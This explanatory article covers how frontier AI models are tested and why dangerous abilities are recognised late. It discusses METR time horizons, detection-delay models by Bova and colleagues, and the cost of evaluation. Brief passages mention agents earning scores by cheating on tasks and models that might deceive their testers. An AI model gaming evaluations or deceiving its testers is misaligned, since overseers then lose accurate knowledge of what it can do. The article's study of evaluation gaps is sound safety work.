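# Slow feedback in evaluating frontier AI systems and the late recognition of capability milestones

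## How frontier models are tested, and what late recognition means

Recognition lag is the time between an AI system first having an ability and the responsible people acknowledging that it does. The term applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and test these models, and government institutes and nonprofit evaluators also test them. Testing is necessary because nobody specifies a model's abilities in advance. A developer chooses the data, training method and computing budget, then has to find out which abilities the model has. As Pillay wrote in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (2024), developers do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do.

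The delay matters because developers have tied precautions to abilities. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer, evaluator or law calls for a different response, such as tighter security or a narrower release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term "capability milestone" is looser and covers any level of ability that people treat as significant, whether or not a rule depends on it. If a model crosses a threshold in March and its developer finds out in June, the precautions arrive three months late, even if everyone follows the rule.

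### The life of a model

During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model, a large neural network, learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Developers occasionally save a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, which staff can test while the run continues. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and, through reinforcement learning, on tasks where success earns a reward, so that it follows instructions, writes code and uses tools. The Frontier Model Forum points out that benchmark results from an early-stage model may not be very informative before fine-tuning. A poor score at a checkpoint could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that later training has yet to bring it out.

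Many developers then use the model in their own work before the public can, a practice called internal deployment. This work can include building the next model. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, gives its agents' unaided success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Some abilities already carry risk at this stage. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires a wide release, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model able to act autonomously or deceive its testers could cause trouble in a controlled setting, and that a sophisticated adversary might steal a dangerous model before its release.

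Testing around release ranges from quick automated checks to studies that take much more effort. Light automated checks during training give early warnings, and developers look more closely when results jump away from the usual pattern. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Harder assessments check whether the model can perform a particular step that experts think holds attackers back. These take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. In the most realistic tests, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for an attack, some with the model and some without, to measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do with the model. These studies take so much effort that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. Developers may also bring in outside testers,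 or release the model to a limited group while assessments continue.

After release, the developer ships updates and new tools, and users build software around the model, so the system people use gradually diverges from the one that was last formally tested.

### Benchmarks, agent tasks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models and repeat the comparison later. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in fields from philosophy to law. Pillay reported scores of 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.3% for its successor o1. Scores that high are no longer meaningful, partly because some of the official answers in large question sets are wrong. A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer measures differences between them. This can happen quickly, as when models beat GLUE,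 a 2018 test of language understanding, within a year and matched people on its harder replacement within two.

In an agent task, the model has to produce a piece of work instead of an answer. The tester places it in a computing environment with a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The resulting agent works through many steps until it submits something or uses up its budget. Elicitation is the tester's effort to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a suite of tasks that starts with picking out the shell script among four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on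 graphics chips takes eight hours.

Those times come from human baselines, which measure how long skilled people take to do the same task, or how well they do it. Kwa and colleagues at the nonprofit evaluator METR gathered more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. The people averaged about five years of relevant experience. On the longer software tasks, they worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for speed. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and estimated the length themselves when no attempt succeeded.

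A baseline time also depends heavily on who does the task. On a handful of issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" in this literature is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

### The time horizon and the capability index

The time horizon summarizes such results in one number, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The horizon therefore measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours. It usually finishes faster than a person would.

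The calculation assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped logistic curve. Write *t* for the human time a task takes, *h* for the model's 50% horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At *t* = *h* the fraction is one half, whatever the steepness. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a *β* close to 1. With *β* = 1 the formula reduces to *h*/(*h* + *t*), which predicts roughly a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

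To fit the curve, METR typically runs each model about eight times on each task and marks every run pass or fail. It then finds, for each model, the *h* and *β* that make these results most probable. Tasks from a large family of near-duplicates get less weight so that they don't dominate the fit. METR estimates the margin of error by repeating the fit on randomly resampled families, tasks and attempts.

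Such a fit needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Near the top of the suite the failures run out, and the estimate starts to depend on the assumed shape of the curve instead of on data. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and had failed a few very short tasks. When the reviewer changed those failures to successes, which can only improve the record, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit occasional failures on easy tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite then in use.

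There is a separate dispute over what time horizons mean outside the test suite. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, but much real work does not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations of the time horizon greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do. His objection applies mostly to inferring what a model can do at work from its time horizon, and less to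 using horizons to rank models on the same tasks.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. A single benchmark may go from too hard to saturated in a few model generations, but an index can cover a wider range of ability by using old tests for weak models and new tests for strong ones. An index still reflects the biases of its benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that the recent speed-up in its measures may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. An index also has no natural unit, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between their scores.

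### Five dates

Recognition of an ability involves five separate events:

1. The ability exists.
2. Somebody runs a test suitable for showing it.
3. The tester knows the result.
4. People outside the testing organization know it.
5. The responsible people acknowledge the ability in a decision, for example by applying the safeguards attached to a threshold.

Recognition lag is the time from the first date to the fifth. Detection lag is the part of that time up to the third date, when a test result first shows the ability. The last two dates can come in either order, since a company may act on a result months before it publishes anything.

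The roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should in theory take about a day, but METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff must set up access, choose a harness, restart broken runs, and check by hand whether the agent earned its score by cheating. Publication can take much longer, because METR releases an estimate only once the model is public and it trusts the number.

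"Known outside" is also a matter of degree. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published their conclusions a week later, on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

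Nobody observes the first date, when an ability appears. If a model fails a test in January and its successor passes in April, the tester can say only that the ability appeared somewhere in between. Public charts don't show this uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues plot each model's horizon against its release date, by which time the developer may have had the model for a while.

Suppose a developer tests every *T* months, each test always detects the ability if it is present, and the model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any moment between two tests. The wait from the crossing to the next test then averages *T*/2 and is at most *T*. With quarterly tests, that is a month and a half on average and at most three months. If running and checking each test takes a further time *s*, the detection lag averages *T*/2 + *s*, and testing twice as often halves only the first term.

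Each assumption makes testing look better than it is. Real tests can miss abilities, and accounting for this requires a fuller probability model. Much outside testing also follows releases instead of a fixed schedule, so *T* becomes the time between models. It is then also doubtful that new abilities appear evenly over that time, since they mostly arise during training runs rather than after a model is finished.

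### What a lag costs when progress is fast

The same lag does more harm when abilities grow faster. If a quantity doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of *L* months.

Two values of *D* are useful for the time horizon, one for the long-run trend and one for the faster recent pace. For the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025, and METR (2026) got 196 days when it re-estimated the trend with a newer task suite. For the recent pace, Newsroom America gives four months for METR's plot before the November 2026 update, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from about 3.3-fold growth a year to tenfold, which would mean a doubling every 3.6 months.

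| Lag (L) | Growth if D = 7 months | Growth if D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8.0 times |

If a developer learns six months late that its best model had reached a ten-hour horizon, its newest model may by then have a horizon of about 18 hours at the slower pace, or about 28 hours at the faster pace. To keep this growth from rising, the lag has to shrink in proportion to *D*. If *D* falls from seven months to four, the developer would have to cut the lag from six months to less than three and a half to hold the growth at 1.8 times.

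A 2.8-fold increase in time horizon does not mean a 2.8-fold increase in danger, and equal multiples may not even represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On an index that rises by a steady number of points a year, the progress missed during a delay is the yearly rate times the length of the delay. Infobae reports that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that faster rate, a delay of the same length misses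 nearly twice as many points.

### Cases that strain the definition

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model may fail a test with the tools available today and pass with tools released later. If a model fails in January and then passes, unchanged, with a better harness published in June, the date its ability began depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, the ability existed in January and was recognized at least five months late, but if the system includes the harness, the ability began in June. The second definition suits most questions about present risk, since nobody could have used the ability in January. It works badly for a developer about to publish a model for anyone to download, who cannot withdraw it when a better harness appears. A workable compromise is to date the ability from when a sufficient harness became available to people likely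 to use it. Testers then add to the lag if they overlook an available harness, but not if they fail to foresee a new one.

Other abilities improve gradually, with no distinct point at which a model acquires them. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If the rise was steady, the rate passed 30% in May and 40% in August. Raising the milestone by ten percentage points therefore moves its date by three months, about the interval between quarterly tests. A lag measured against a gradual trend is meaningful only if evaluators state the level they used, preferably one chosen before they saw the scores.

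Vague wording can make a milestone harder to date than gradual progress does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold that people call "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already; the blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The phrase alone doesn't specify a rate or a period of comparison, so the date of the crossing depends on how it is read. About six weeks before Cotra wrote, a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card put it at about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased models. If "dramatic" means 1.5 times, the recognition can be dated to late September. If it means 2, METR's central estimate is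 roughly at the threshold, and if it means 3, Anthropic probably hasn't crossed it yet. METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3 times, includes all these readings. Better tests would narrow the range, but they can't settle what "dramatic" means.

The fifth date can also come before the first, which makes the lag negative. Often this is deliberate. Some developers apply safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and finish the detailed assessment afterwards, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes. They act without claiming that the ability exists, and if it doesn't, the result is some unneeded caution. Later evidence can, however, contradict an announcement that a model has reached a milestone. Infobae reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence,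 because people had given them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. If a company declared a tenfold acceleration based on such a poll, it would have a fifth date but no first date, and nobody could compute a lag until the ability arrived.

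## A mathematical model of detection delay

The average detection lag of *T*/2 + *s* holds only if every test detects an ability that is present. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out how late detection comes when tests can miss an ability. They focused on dangerous capabilities, but the mathematics applies to any ability that testers can rank from lesser to greater.

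### Test sensitivity and the estimate

Bova and colleagues place all tests on one scale of severity, *y*. In computer security, a low-severity test might involve explaining a known software flaw, and a high-severity test might involve finding an unknown one. The system's true level, *y_t*, rises over time, and nobody observes it directly. The tester's estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detected the ability. By assumption, a system fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

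Tests below the true level can still miss. The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate of detection per unit of severity around level *y*, so it can exceed 1. Across a very short stretch of the scale, *du*, the chance of a detection is *r*(*u*) *du*. If *r* is constant across a whole unit, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − e^(−*r*), which is 39% at *r* = 0.5 and 86% at *r* = 2.

The estimate comes out at *y* or lower only if every test between *y* and *y_t* misses. To find the chance of that, cut the interval into short slices. The slice at *u* misses with probability 1 − *r*(*u*) *du*, and multiplying these probabilities together gives, as the slices shrink,

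F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

*F*(*y*) is the probability that the highest detected level is at most *y*. Bova and colleagues derive the formula differently. The highest detected level is *y* only if the tests at *y* detect and all the tests above it miss, so the probability density is *f*(*y*) = *r*(*y*)*F*(*y*). Dividing by *F* gives d(ln *F*)/d*y* = *r*, and integrating down from *y_t*, where *F* = 1, gives the same exponential.

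### Bias and the chance of detection

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. On a scale that starts at zero, it works out as

Bias = E[ŷ] − y_t = −∫ F(y) dy, with the integral running from 0 to y_t

For constant *r* this equals −(1 − e^(−*r* *y_t*))/*r*, which soon approaches −1/*r*. Testers then underestimate the system by two units on average at *r* = 0.5, and by half a unit at *r* = 2. The bias is negative under Bova and colleagues' definition because the estimate is below the true value, although they call it positive.

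Now fix a threshold at level *y\**. The testers detect the crossing if at least one test between the threshold and the system's true level picks it up:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

Only tests between the threshold and the system's own level can detect the crossing. Passing a test below the threshold does not show that the system has crossed it, and the system fails every test above its own level. At the moment of crossing, this interval is empty, so the chance of detection is zero. The chance grows only as the system moves further past the threshold.

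### A worked example

If *r* is constant and the system has passed the threshold by a distance *x*, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*rx*). This reaches one half at *x* = ln 2 / *r*, or about 0.69/*r*. One unit of *x* is a doubling of the time horizon, which took about four months at the recent pace and seven months on the long-run trend.

| Sensitivity r | Distance past the threshold at even odds | Delay at 4 months a unit | Delay at 7 months a unit | Delay to 95% chance at 4 months a unit |
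|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 units | 5.5 months | 9.7 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 0.7 units | 2.8 months | 4.9 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 0.35 units | 1.4 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay in months because the system reaches the harder tests sooner, but it does not reduce how far the system is past the threshold when it is detected. At *r* = 0.5, the system's time horizon is about 2.6 times the threshold at either pace when the probability of detection reaches 50%.

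Running the same tests more often does not help with this part of the delay. Bova and colleagues assume that results persist, so a test that missed the ability last month will miss it again, and only tests between the system's old and new levels add information. If *D* is the number of months per unit and sensitivity stays constant however far the ability climbs, the average detection lag becomes

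D/r + T/2 + s

With *D* = 4, *r* = 0.5, quarterly tests and two weeks to run and check each one, the delay is 8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10 months. Testing monthly would shorten it by one month, and doubling the sensitivity would shorten it by four.

Persistence is too strict an assumption for real agents, whose results vary from run to run. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs would therefore recover some missed detections, but not those on tasks where the agent fails every time.

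The values of *r* here are illustrative. In their example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5 and let the ability rise one unit per time step. They report average lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps, which correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, respectively. They did not estimate *r* for any real test suite. They explain that this is hard because evaluators combine several suites, false positives happen, the rate of misses may change as systems improve, and measuring *r* would take separate experiments to calibrate each test.

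### When sensitivity runs out above the threshold

If *r* is zero everywhere above the threshold, the integral is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero no matter how capable the system becomes. The estimate stays at or below the threshold while the true level keeps rising, so each further unit of ability adds one unit to the error. A test suite that stops at the threshold can show that a system is close to the threshold, but cannot show that the system has crossed it.

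Extending the tests a distance *w* past the threshold raises the chance of detection to at most 1 − e^(−*rw*). With *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, the maximum is 39%, and waiting longer does not raise it. The chance of detection can reach 50% only if *rw* is at least ln 2.

Bova and colleagues work through a milder case in which sensitivity drops to 0.1 one unit above the threshold. For the weaker of their two suites, the chance of missing the crossing over the whole scale rises from just under 0.1 to 0.4. The average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because it covers only detected crossings, and many of the slow detections have become misses. When misses are included, the chance of detection reaches 50% at 2.9 units past the threshold instead of 1.4. At four months a unit, that is a delay of nearly a year instead of five and a half months. An average lag is therefore hard to interpret without the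 share of crossings that the tests missed.

Strong tests further up the scale do not make up for weak ones just above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues reversed the arrangement, so that sensitivity was 0.1 until one unit past the threshold and high after that, the average lag grew by about one unit, because the system had to pass through the weakly tested range before the more sensitive tests could detect anything.

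They also give reasons to expect sensitivity to fall at the top of the scale. Harder tests may take longer to design, and competition leaves developers less time and money for them. In a simulation where investment in tests started high and then dropped quickly, the estimates grew more accurate for a while, then fell far behind just past the threshold. A record of accurate estimates is weak evidence that the next one will be accurate, unless the testers have kept building tests for the next level.

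### What happens when testers can't afford the hard tasks

The 2024 framework takes sensitivity as given. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) derives it from costs, using METR's data on AI agents. For each AI system, Bova regressed the logarithm of the cost of generating an attempt on the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, allowing for the lower cost of failed attempts. Cost roughly doubled when human time doubled. Because each system has its own regression, the estimates leave out any fall in prices between generations. They also leave out staff time, which Bova lists as an extension.

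He then forecast the success curve of the best AI system every three months from 2025 to 2030. In this forecast, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the steepness *β* of the curve stayed at the average of the fitted values. At each date, a full evaluation covered all task lengths at which the system's success rate was between 10% and 90%. With *β* = 1, close to the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths run from one ninth of the time horizon to nine times the horizon, and tasks longer than the horizon account for 90% of the cost.

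When the budget covered only part of a full evaluation, Bova dropped the hardest tasks first. He simulated many such evaluations and recorded how often each of two estimates crossed its threshold. One was METR's logistic estimate of the time horizon, with a threshold of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. Some copies of the paper lose the superscript and print "220 seconds". Bova describes the threshold as roughly two weeks, which is right for continuous time, but at 40 hours a week it is more than seven weeks of work.

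The other estimate, which Bova calls business as usual, was a weighted score. It multiplied the success rate at each difficulty level by that level, measured in doublings of human seconds, and summed the results. Its threshold was 62.5, roughly what a system at the 2^20-second horizon would score on a full evaluation.

Under tight budgets, the logistic estimate's detection rate still rose steeply at the threshold, with no added lag. The weighted score worked well only near the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing later, and more simulated runs ended without any detection.

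A rough calculation from Bova's formulas, which takes *β* = 1 and ignores random variation, gives a full-budget score of about 60 at the threshold, close to his 62.5.

| Share of full budget | Longest task kept | Success rate on that task | Delay of the weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 times the horizon | 10% | none |
| 50% | 4.6 times | 18% | 7 months |
| 25% | 2.3 times | 30% | 20 months |
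| 10% | equal to the horizon | 50% | 54 months |

The weighted score lags because dropping the hard tasks removes their points but leaves the pass mark unchanged, so the system has to improve enough to earn those points on other tasks. The end date may also explain some of the runs without a detection. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is late 2029. Another 0.8 doublings would bring the horizon to the 291-hour threshold around the middle of 2030, which leaves little time for a late detection.

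The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the weighted score. A tester who knew how hard the missing tasks were could lower the pass mark to suit the shorter test, and most of the delay would disappear. The logistic estimate adjusts for this automatically because it uses each task's length. Bova's result is good evidence for recording task difficulty, but weaker evidence that every percentage score must lag. Developers risk the problem he describes if they set a threshold as a share of tasks solved and then change the tasks without changing the share.

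### How well the premises hold

Both papers put ability on a single scale, and benchmark scores give this some support. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single underlying factor accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that one number per system predicts benchmark scores well, but it cites an analysis that found a second component, which roughly corresponds to strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

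The remaining differences can be large for particular abilities. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes across science questions, mathematics contests and software, but METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress even at four months a doubling. A single scale can therefore be used within software work, but a threshold for a particular ability has to be measured with tests of that ability.

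Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty, as Fithian found for METR's tasks. A constant *r* per doubling would then be wrong for parts of the scale, but the general formula would still apply because it lets *r* vary.

False positives are a bigger problem for the 2024 framework. Its estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so one mistaken pass far up the scale can raise it. If a suite has 20 independent tests above a system's true level and each gives a false positive 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false positive is 18%. Adding tests raises both the sensitivity and this risk. Agents sometimes pass by cheating, so METR checks suspicious runs by hand. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded false positives to keep the mathematics tractable. False positives affect a logistic estimate less because it uses all the results instead of only the highest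 one.

The fixed slope is harder to judge. Bova found that the fitted slopes varied considerably and fixed them for simplicity. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, suggests that the slope depends partly on the test suite. The estimated slope exceeds 1 for 15 of 32 AI systems on METR's older suite but for only one of 20 on the newer one. However, when METR compared ways of predicting results on task families left out of the fit, using one slope for all systems worked best. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added noise that outweighed the benefit. A fixed slope is sensible for a forecast, but it leaves out a source of error that real testers face.

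Bova assumed steady doubling every seven months, which was already in doubt. Kwa and colleagues had noted that systems from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, though on few data points. A faster pace shortens the weighted score's delay in months, since the 50% budget delays the score by one doubling of ability at any pace. It also makes testing more expensive sooner. Bova's budgets are shares of the cost of a full evaluation, so they grow with it. If that cost doubles with each doubling of the horizon, a fixed sum that initially paid for a full evaluation covers half of one after one doubling and a tenth after 3.3. The drop to a tenth takes 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one.

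### The logistic estimate without hard tasks

In the simulation, the range of task lengths rises with the AI system's horizon. Even a budget of 10% leaves tasks as long as that horizon, where the system fails half the time, so the data used to fit the logistic curve always include failures. The simulated results also come from a logistic curve, so the estimator assumes exactly the right shape.

Real suites do not gain longer tasks automatically. METR's suite, which it reviewed in March 2026, had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. With *β* = 1, a system at Bova's 291-hour threshold would succeed on about 91% of 30-hour tasks and on a higher share of shorter ones. Every task in the suite would be too short for the range he requires for a full evaluation, which starts at 32 hours at that threshold.

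An estimate from such results depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks that take people 32 hours. If *β* is 1, its horizon is about 290 hours. If *β* is 1.3, the horizon is about 175 hours and the system is still well short of the threshold. If *β* is 0.7, the horizon is about 750 hours and the system crossed the threshold more than a doubling ago. Results from tasks in a narrow band near 90% success do little to determine the slope. If the system passes every task, the fit has no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always matches the results slightly better.

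Errors of this kind have appeared at much shorter horizons. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four hours. These failures pulled the fitted curve down, giving an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. Only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, so the estimate depended on a few results. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was near the top of the suite's range, METR's alternative curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, or two to four months of progress. The intervals METR published in 2026 were wider still.

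Bova's result therefore holds for budget cuts that leave enough tasks near the system's level, but not for a suite that the system has outgrown. METR considered its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, about four doublings below the simulation's threshold of 291 hours. Once a system has outgrown the suite, the logistic method can support a claim that its horizon exceeds some length within the suite, but it cannot date the crossing of that threshold. Kwa and colleagues write that measuring a horizon of a given length takes many tasks of about that length, with matching human baselines. They add that such a set of tasks can be impractical to build, especially because realistic hard tasks often must be graded by hand.

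## The time and cost of testing, and tests that models outgrow

To test a model on 32-hour tasks, somebody has to write each task, time people on it, run the model on it several times, read what the model did and score the result. Each step tends to take longer for longer tasks. If models' horizons double every four months and a new set of tasks takes eight months to prepare, horizons will have quadrupled by the time the set is ready.

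### Building tasks and timing people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker, so a model has to find its own way in.

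Tests of whether a model can discover software flaws need flaws that nobody has published, because the model may have seen public ones in training. Testers can't responsibly keep these flaws secret for long, because the software's maintainers need to know about a flaw to fix it. Once the maintainers publish the fix, the flaw is no longer a fair test for later models.

The cost of human baselines is easier to estimate. If a team wants fifty tasks of 32 hours each and has two people attempt every task, it needs 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues collected for their whole study. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed $150 an hour when it estimated the cost of skilled work on AI training code. At that rate, the baselines would cost $480,000. Fithian gives about four attempts per task as typical for METR's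 suite, which would double the cost to $960,000. Recruitment, bonuses or a higher rate for specialists would then take the total past a million dollars.

The table extends the calculation to other lengths. It assumes fifty tasks, four full-length attempts at each and twenty people working full time. Some real attempts would end early, which would lower the figures a little.

| Length of each task | Hours of work | Cost at $150 an hour | Time for twenty people |
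|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,600 | $240,000 | 2 weeks |
| 32 hours | 6,400 | $960,000 | 8 weeks |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 33,400 | $5 million | 10 months |

Hiring more people shortens the times in the last column, but each person has to be qualified and new to the task. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow almost sixfold in ten months. A team that began timing people on month-long tasks when the best model's horizon was one week would probably finish after models had passed one month.

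Evaluators therefore estimate many of the task times. By Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in METR's suite have no valid measured time, often because too few people succeeded. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these gaps are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in human task times widened the time horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors across tasks partly cancel. Errors in the same direction would have a larger effect. If the human times were all too long, or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is almost five months of progress at the recent pace.

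METR's averages also leave out the people who failed. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, because the successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people fail. By his estimate, models crossed any given horizon about one and a half to two months earlier than METR's chart shows. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried.

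He could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time. If they did, the times recorded for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and METR's method understates how fast horizons are growing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. A sample that is uniformly too fast or too slow shifts the whole curve and doesn't change the doubling time, but it can still make the estimated date of a threshold crossing wrong by months.

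### How long the runs take

The Information reports that researchers at the International Conference on Machine Learning described models that can work on one task for hours or days, so testing them can take just as long. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a panel there that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". He said that evaluating a model could then take longer than training it, which could slow the development of the next one.

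Brown's point is about elapsed time. If a test has *N* tasks, *k* runs of each and *d* hours per run, the total computing time is *N* × *k* × *d* hours. A tester with enough computers can do all the runs at once, but still has to wait *d* hours for the result. The table assumes fifty tasks with eight runs each, or 400 runs.

| Length of one run | Total running time | Wait if all runs start together | Wait if 100 can run at once |
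|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 6,000 hours | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| 1 week | 67,200 hours | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 268,800 hours | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |

More computers can remove the difference between the last two columns, but they can't make the wait shorter than one run. Some steps in a run have to happen in order, as when an agent needs the result of one experiment before it can plan the next. Faster chips speed up the agent's writing and reasoning, but not a laboratory experiment that takes a week.

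Mistakes lengthen the wait, because testers often discover only after looking at the results that a tool was broken or a time limit was too short. If a run takes 15 hours, they can fix the problem and have new results the next day, but if it takes four weeks, one repeat brings the wait to eight weeks, even with unlimited computers. Training a model takes weeks or months, so two or three rounds of four-week runs could well take longer than training, as Brown expects.

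Total computing cost varies much more from test to test. On Zero Energy, a median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget. At that price, 400 runs would cost about $67,000, much less than the human baselines for fifty 32-hour tasks. Tasks that involve training AI models are far more expensive because they require computing for the agent's experiments as well as for the agent itself. The Decoder reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 a run in one such test. At that limit, 400 runs would cost $4 million.

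Budgets may have to rise further to match how people use the models. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Giving each of the 400 runs one day's budget would cost about $1 million at the median level and $9 million at the 90th percentile. A developer presumably pays less than list price to run its own model, but an outside evaluator pays full price unless it has a special arrangement.

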